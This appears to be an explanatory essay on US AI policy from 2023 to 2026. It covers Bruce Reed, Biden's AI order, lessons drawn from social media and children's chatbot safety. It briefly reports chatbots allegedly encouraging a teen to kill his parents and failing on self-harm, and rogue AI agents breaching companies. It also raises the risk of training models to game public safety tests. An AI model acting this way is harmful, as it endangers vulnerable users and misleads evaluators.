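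Reed discussed the commitments with CNN that day, three months before his better-known autumn remarks. Diamond (2023) quotes him in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* calling them "a first step" and "a bridge to where we need to go". He expected the outside testing to "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation". He said he had pressed the companies to make the commitments as robust as possible, because the bridge to regulation had to be "a sturdy one".

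Critics doubted the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. White House officials admitted to CNN that they had no means of enforcing them. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no clear benchmarks for judging whether a company had kept its word, and the White House could not say when anyone would check. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". James Steyer, who had written with Reed in 2020 and would hire him in 2025, warned that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on such pledges.

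These critics agreed with the White House more than it may seem. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) reports that Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, also wanted Congress to grant the "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". They disagreed over whether to accept companies' promises while waiting for a law. Reed's approach got companies to agree to outside testing within months, which legislation could hardly have done, but Congress passed no such law before Biden left office.

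### Whether the order was heavy-handed

Reed later put more emphasis on cooperation. He told Sidecar that the order "was never a heavy handed regulation" and that the voluntary commitments were the most important things in it. He said the White House was trying to write "a code of best practices" and could not use an executive order to exceed its legal authority. In May 2026 he went further, telling Hendrix that the administration's safeguards for frontier (most advanced) models "were all guardrails that the companies voluntarily agreed to".

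That last claim is wrong, at least if it covers the reporting duty. On January 29, 2024, the day Reed was due to convene the AI Council, the White House announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems" to report vital information, especially test results. The companies may have been willing to share it. But a company that later changed its mind could have dropped its promises and would still have owed the government a report.

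The milder claim, that the order wasn't heavy-handed, is easier to defend. The duty applied to very few developers, and nobody needed a license to train or release a model. Submitting existing test results would have cost little compared with training at that scale.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, described the draft order as "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The US Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups NetChoice and the Software and Information Industry Association also argued that it threatened innovation. Amazon, Google and Meta, which had all signed the July commitments, belonged to all three groups. This casts some doubt on Reed's recollection that the companies were "eager", though a company can sincerely support a promise and still oppose a legal requirement on the same subject.

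The criticism looks weak as a complaint about paperwork, because the critics had little evidence that the reports were already slowing anyone down. It is more persuasive as a fear of what would come next, since Reed had said in July that outside testing would pave the way for regulation.

The order also did a good deal to promote AI. It sped up visas for foreign specialists. By January 2024 the government had started a pilot program that gave researchers computing power, data and AI models, with contributions from 11 federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners. The government was also hiring AI specialists.

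Reed has since argued that safety and innovation mostly support each other. "Safe AI is going to make adoption easier," he told Hendrix, and he denied that safety would slow the technology down. He told Sidecar that medical breakthroughs alone could make AI "worth the trouble". He said that "in theory" he supported Silicon Valley's motto of moving fast and breaking things, but that "You can't just leave a bunch of wreckage" by the road.

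Reed's argument that safety is good for business works best when the customer is the person at risk. Parents who think a chatbot is dangerous can refuse to buy it, so its maker has a reason to make it safer. But a tenant doesn't choose the landlord's screening software, and a grandmother who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice isn't the cloning company's customer. In such cases a safer product may bring its maker no extra sales, so somebody has to require the safeguards. Reed also favors laws, but his business argument is least convincing for the harms that the order had to weigh.

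### What ended in January 2025 and what survived

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with many of Biden's other orders. Some accounts give the date as January 23, when Trump signed a separate order on AI. That order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave the budget office 60 days to revise the rules on the government's own use of AI.

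Reed told Sidecar, "A lot of this stuff is still in effect." He gave no examples, and the claim is truer of some parts than others. The instruction to collect reports from AI developers ended with the order, although the Defense Production Act itself remained law. Agencies could withdraw their guidance on housing and hiring, but the Fair Housing Act still applied to landlords who used biased software. The national security memorandum was a separate document, so revoking the order did not cancel it. The companies' promises had never depended on the order, so its revocation in January 2025 did not change them, but they were never legally binding.

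In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026, the department had a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same body renamed again. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

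In May 2026 Reed wrote that the Trump White House was "reviving advanced review of cutting-edge models" because of Claude Mythos. That was too hopeful. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined the order Trump signed. An earlier draft had proposed only that companies share models voluntarily, and the final version was lighter still. Third Way, a center-left think tank, complained that presidents had "built up and torn down" the safeguards for frontier models several times since 2023, and argued that developers could not plan around shifting standards.

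## The argument from social media for acting sooner

Biden signed his AI order before the technology had done much harm that anyone could count, and the memory of social media was part of the case for hurrying. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Government mostly left social media companies alone while they grew.
2. Serious harm to young people followed.
3. AI is spreading faster, so by the time researchers can prove that a product is harmful, more children will be using it and its maker will depend on the income.
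4. Government should therefore make rules for AI before the proof is complete.

The conclusion also needs an assumption that people who make the argument seldom defend: that early rules would have prevented much of the harm.

### From Section 230 to AI

In October 2023, it was Biden who made this argument publicly. Boak and O'Brien report that he linked young Americans' mental health problems to the government's slow response to social media. Jeff Zients recalled Biden saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace", but that remark was about AI and did not mention social media. Reed is not known to have made the comparison himself in 2023 or 2024. He probably agreed with it, because he had attacked social media companies before taking office and compared AI with them soon after leaving.

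In 2020, Reed criticized Section 230, the 1996 law shielding internet companies from lawsuits over users' posts. According to Insurance Journal, he called the law an enemy of children in a book chapter and said it gave companies a financial reason to encourage hate and abuse. Techdirt's *Biden's Top Tech Advisor Trots Out Dangerous Ideas For 'Reforming' Section 230* (2020) attacks an article by Reed and James Steyer, quoting it at length. Reed and Steyer suggested that Congress could remove the protection for particular wrongs such as revenge porn, or keep it only for platforms that make reasonable efforts to moderate. They preferred "throwing out Section 230 and starting over", which would make platforms responsible for any content that earned them money and for harmful content that their algorithms promoted. At the book's online launch, Reed said it was "long past time" to hold the big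 platforms accountable as newspapers and broadcasters are, according to ITPro's *Biden team signals president-elect may target Section 230 and data privacy*.

Reed applied the lesson of social media to AI in the Mashable interview that Creative Collaboration reposted on April 1, 2025. He said social media companies had ignored children's privacy and safety, and "we ended up with a youth mental health crisis". He thought there was still time to set safeguards for AI before its business practices became entrenched. He told Sidecar, probably in late 2025, that "nobody wants to be the next Facebook", and that AI was doing the most damage where it was "hypercharging social media". By May 2026 he was more worried. He told Hendrix that the country was "in the process of making the same mistake", though he thought it was not too late. He complained that Washington was "largely absent from the scene".

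Politicians of both parties now make this argument. Semafor quotes Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, as saying, "We made this mistake with social media companies".

### Whether social media caused the harm

Reed treats this as settled, saying in his June 2026 talk with Chris Lehane, published by OpenAI, that "all the studies" showed something of a loneliness crisis. That is too strong, because the Mashable article notes that some experts don't think social media drove the rise in mental illness among the young, and Semafor describes some of the research on technology and children as contested.

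The question is hard to answer because unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, so a link between heavy use and depression doesn't show which came first. Comparing decades doesn't solve this, since much else in teenagers' lives changed as smartphones spread. Researchers can ask some teenagers to give up social media for a month and compare them with others who keep using it. But a girl who quits alone may lose touch with her friends, so researchers would learn little from her month offline about what would happen if her whole school quit.

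In the same talk, Reed made a narrower claim, that social media had been a disaster for vulnerable children. This is easier to believe, and weak average effects don't refute it. If an app badly harms one user in twenty and slightly cheers up the other nineteen, a study of all twenty may find almost no average effect. But the claim supports narrower rules, such as safeguards for children who talk about hurting themselves.

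He was more careful about schoolwork. He told Hendrix that phones and social media "either contributed to or didn't stop" the decline in reading, which would be true even if they had no effect on it.

The argument for acting early doesn't require certainty about social media, because how much evidence a rule needs depends on what people would lose under it. A few credible cases are enough to justify making chatbots stop encouraging children to kill themselves, since nobody would lose anything worth keeping. Banning teenagers from chatbots altogether needs much better evidence, because it would also take away a tutor.

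Individual cases may also be easier to judge with AI than with social media. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that her son's experiences on its platform contributed to his suicide. Two mothers in Texas then sued too, and one alleged that a chatbot had suggested that her teenager kill his parents. A chatbot conversation usually leaves a written record that a court can read, while it is much harder to reconstruct what years of scrolling did to someone.

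### Whether earlier rules would have prevented it

Congress did act early in one sense, by passing Section 230 before the big social networks existed. A New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable like a newspaper publisher because it set standards for what people posted. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the law so that companies would not be punished for trying to remove bad material. Reed and Steyer quote Cox as saying it was meant to "help clean up the internet", and they blame later court rulings for turning it into a shield for careless platforms.

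If they are right, social media's problems came partly from an early rule that nobody updated. Congress wrote it for the online forums of the 1990s and could not have foreseen algorithmic feeds designed to keep people scrolling. This history supports revising rules often more than it supports making them sooner. The pace of AI development makes keeping rules current even harder, because a law written for this year's chatbots may fit next year's badly.

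Reed and Steyer praised a 2018 change that removed Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly helped sex traffickers. Techdirt replies that the change led Craigslist to close its dating section, which cleared the way for Facebook's dating service, and that it endangered sex workers and made traffickers harder for the police to find. Techdirt is a committed defender of Section 230, and its article offers little evidence for the effects on safety. The Craigslist example is still a fair warning that a company facing uncertain lawsuits may drop a service that a richer rival can afford to keep.

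*Repealing Section 230 Won't Protect Kids Online*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that repeal would address the wrong problem and leave the most dangerous design choices largely untouched. A platform could delete every unlawful post and still keep a 13-year-old scrolling until three in the morning. Reed and Steyer's plan partly met this objection, since it covered what algorithms promote, but it mainly concerned harmful content.

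Reed's proposals for AI focus much more on design. He told Lehane that making a platform "as sticky as possible" for young people was a bad idea, and he opposed targeted advertising to children. This focus also suits chatbots better. They write their own answers, so a law about what users post may not protect their makers anyway.

He added, "This is not like tobacco," arguing that AI companies don't need to addict people young to keep them as customers. That seems optimistic, because a company that sells subscriptions has plenty to gain from a habit that starts at 14, even without showing the child ads.

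### Exaggerated fears and crash tests

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that every new technology sets off a reflex among legislators to "protect the children". The report comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and says many copy measures that did not work for social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose also warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard for companies to follow and might not protect children. The report instead favors transparency, parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

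Past panics are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that this fear is exaggerated. Some fears about children's products were right. Reed writes in his May 2026 article that before the Consumer Product Safety Commission began testing pajamas for fire resistance, burning clothes killed about one American child a week. Within a decade, the deaths had fallen to two a year.

Ambrose and Reed also both want published standards and more openness from companies. They disagree most sharply about age checks. Reed counts a California law as a success. Under that law, device makers and app stores pass on a signal of the user's age, which he says preserves children's privacy.

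Reed uses examples from other industries to support his claim that safety helps adoption. He told Hendrix that half a century of crash testing taught car makers that a safe car was a selling point, which led to a "race to the top". In his article he adds that after Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company, introduced tougher standards for hairdryers in the early 1990s, electrocutions fell from an average of 13 deaths a year to a single death in seven years.

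The hairdryer example is Reed's best evidence that testing saves lives, because a specific danger shrank soon after one change. Road deaths also depend on other factors, such as seat belts, drunk driving and the quality of hospitals. But none of these figures shows that people bought more cars or hairdryers because of the tests. The figures make it hard to argue that safety standards ruin an industry, but that is a weaker claim than Reed's.

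AI is also harder to test than a car. A crash-tested car stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a company can change a chatbot overnight, and the same chatbot can behave well in one conversation and badly in the next. When Hendrix raised this, Reed accepted that it was a big technical challenge but thought agreeing on what is acceptable for children would be harder.

### Companions and state laws

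Reed's most urgent proposal concerns AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. He wants them to be neither dangerous nor addictive, to put children's interests first and to refer serious problems to a human adult. He also wants companies to check ages and alert parents when something goes wrong. He told Hendrix that outright bans would be harder to get past the courts.

Reed sometimes overstates how attached children are to these products. He told Sidecar that a third of kids would rather talk to a chatbot than to a human. Common Sense Media (2026) found that nearly a third of teenagers say talking with AI is at least as satisfying as talking with real-life friends, and many of them may like both equally. The group also reports that more than half of American teenagers use these products regularly, which is worrying enough without exaggeration.

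Reed looks mainly to the states for laws, because Congress has passed little on technology for years. California's 2018 privacy law became a standard for companies nationwide because so many of them are based in the state, and he hopes AI rules will spread the same way. He says Common Sense Media helped pass the age-signal law and a California law on transparency for the most advanced models. He has also praised New York Governor Kathy Hochul for her work on AI companions.

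This strategy depends on Washington letting the states act. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI safety laws, and Steyer objected in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026). Reed's aims also have some federal support. Semafor reported that the White House recommendations included age checks, and in May the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to protect minors from harmful AI companions.

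### The Youth AI Safety Institute

On May 5, 2026, Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, with a budget of $20 million a year. Hendrix reports that Reed will lead it, although the launch announcement said it was still looking for its first executive director. The institute writes safety standards for children's use of AI, tests popular products against them and publishes the results. It also plans to release open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. Reed describes the work as "evaluation, not regulation", and the institute cannot take a product off the market.

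The institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, along with the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy investors. Hendrix asked Reed about the conflict of interest. Reed replied that the companies had no say in the tests, the results or what the institute published, and that Common Sense Media had spent 20 years earning its independence. He said "we get yelled at all the time" by companies whose products Common Sense Media rates. He said it would be great if government did the testing, but the current government was "not in the mood".

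The institute bars current employees and affiliates of its funders from its advisory board, but it will still need the funders' money next year. The announcement doesn't say how much each funder gives, so readers can't tell how badly losing one could hurt the institute.

Common Sense Media's record since then supports Reed. In October 2026 it found that most of the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens failed, according to KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*. The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and did not alert their parents to discussions of self-harm or suicide. This is a damaging finding about a product from OpenAI, whose foundation helps pay for the institute.

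The ratings as a whole are less conclusive. Before the launch, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". The worst rating, "unacceptable risk", went to Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. The AI features in Google Search later received the same rating on the Youth AI Safety Institute's website. Neither xAI nor Google is among the funders named at the launch. The products may simply deserve these ratings, and outsiders could check by running the open-source tests. But publishing the tests also lets a developer train a model to pass them without making it safer in other conversations.

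### Federal testing in 2026

The Trump administration's interest in testing models before release, which Reed welcomed in May, has lasted, but the measures it has produced are voluntary. The best-documented one concerns hacking. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had settled on a framework for such tests, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

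On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Reed helped negotiate in 2023.

These events partly support the lesson Reed and Biden drew from social media. Officials finished the testing framework only after AI agents had broken into companies, so the government again waited for visible trouble. But it responded within months, whereas social media companies went many years without new rules. Tests of hacking ability also don't protect a lonely 14-year-old with an AI companion, so the federal measures leave most of the institute's work undone.

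The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The government has not yet decided what it should do itself. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), quoting The Wall Street Journal, reported on October 3 that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would have 120 days to answer that question. If the 120 days began then, its report is due at the end of January 2027.
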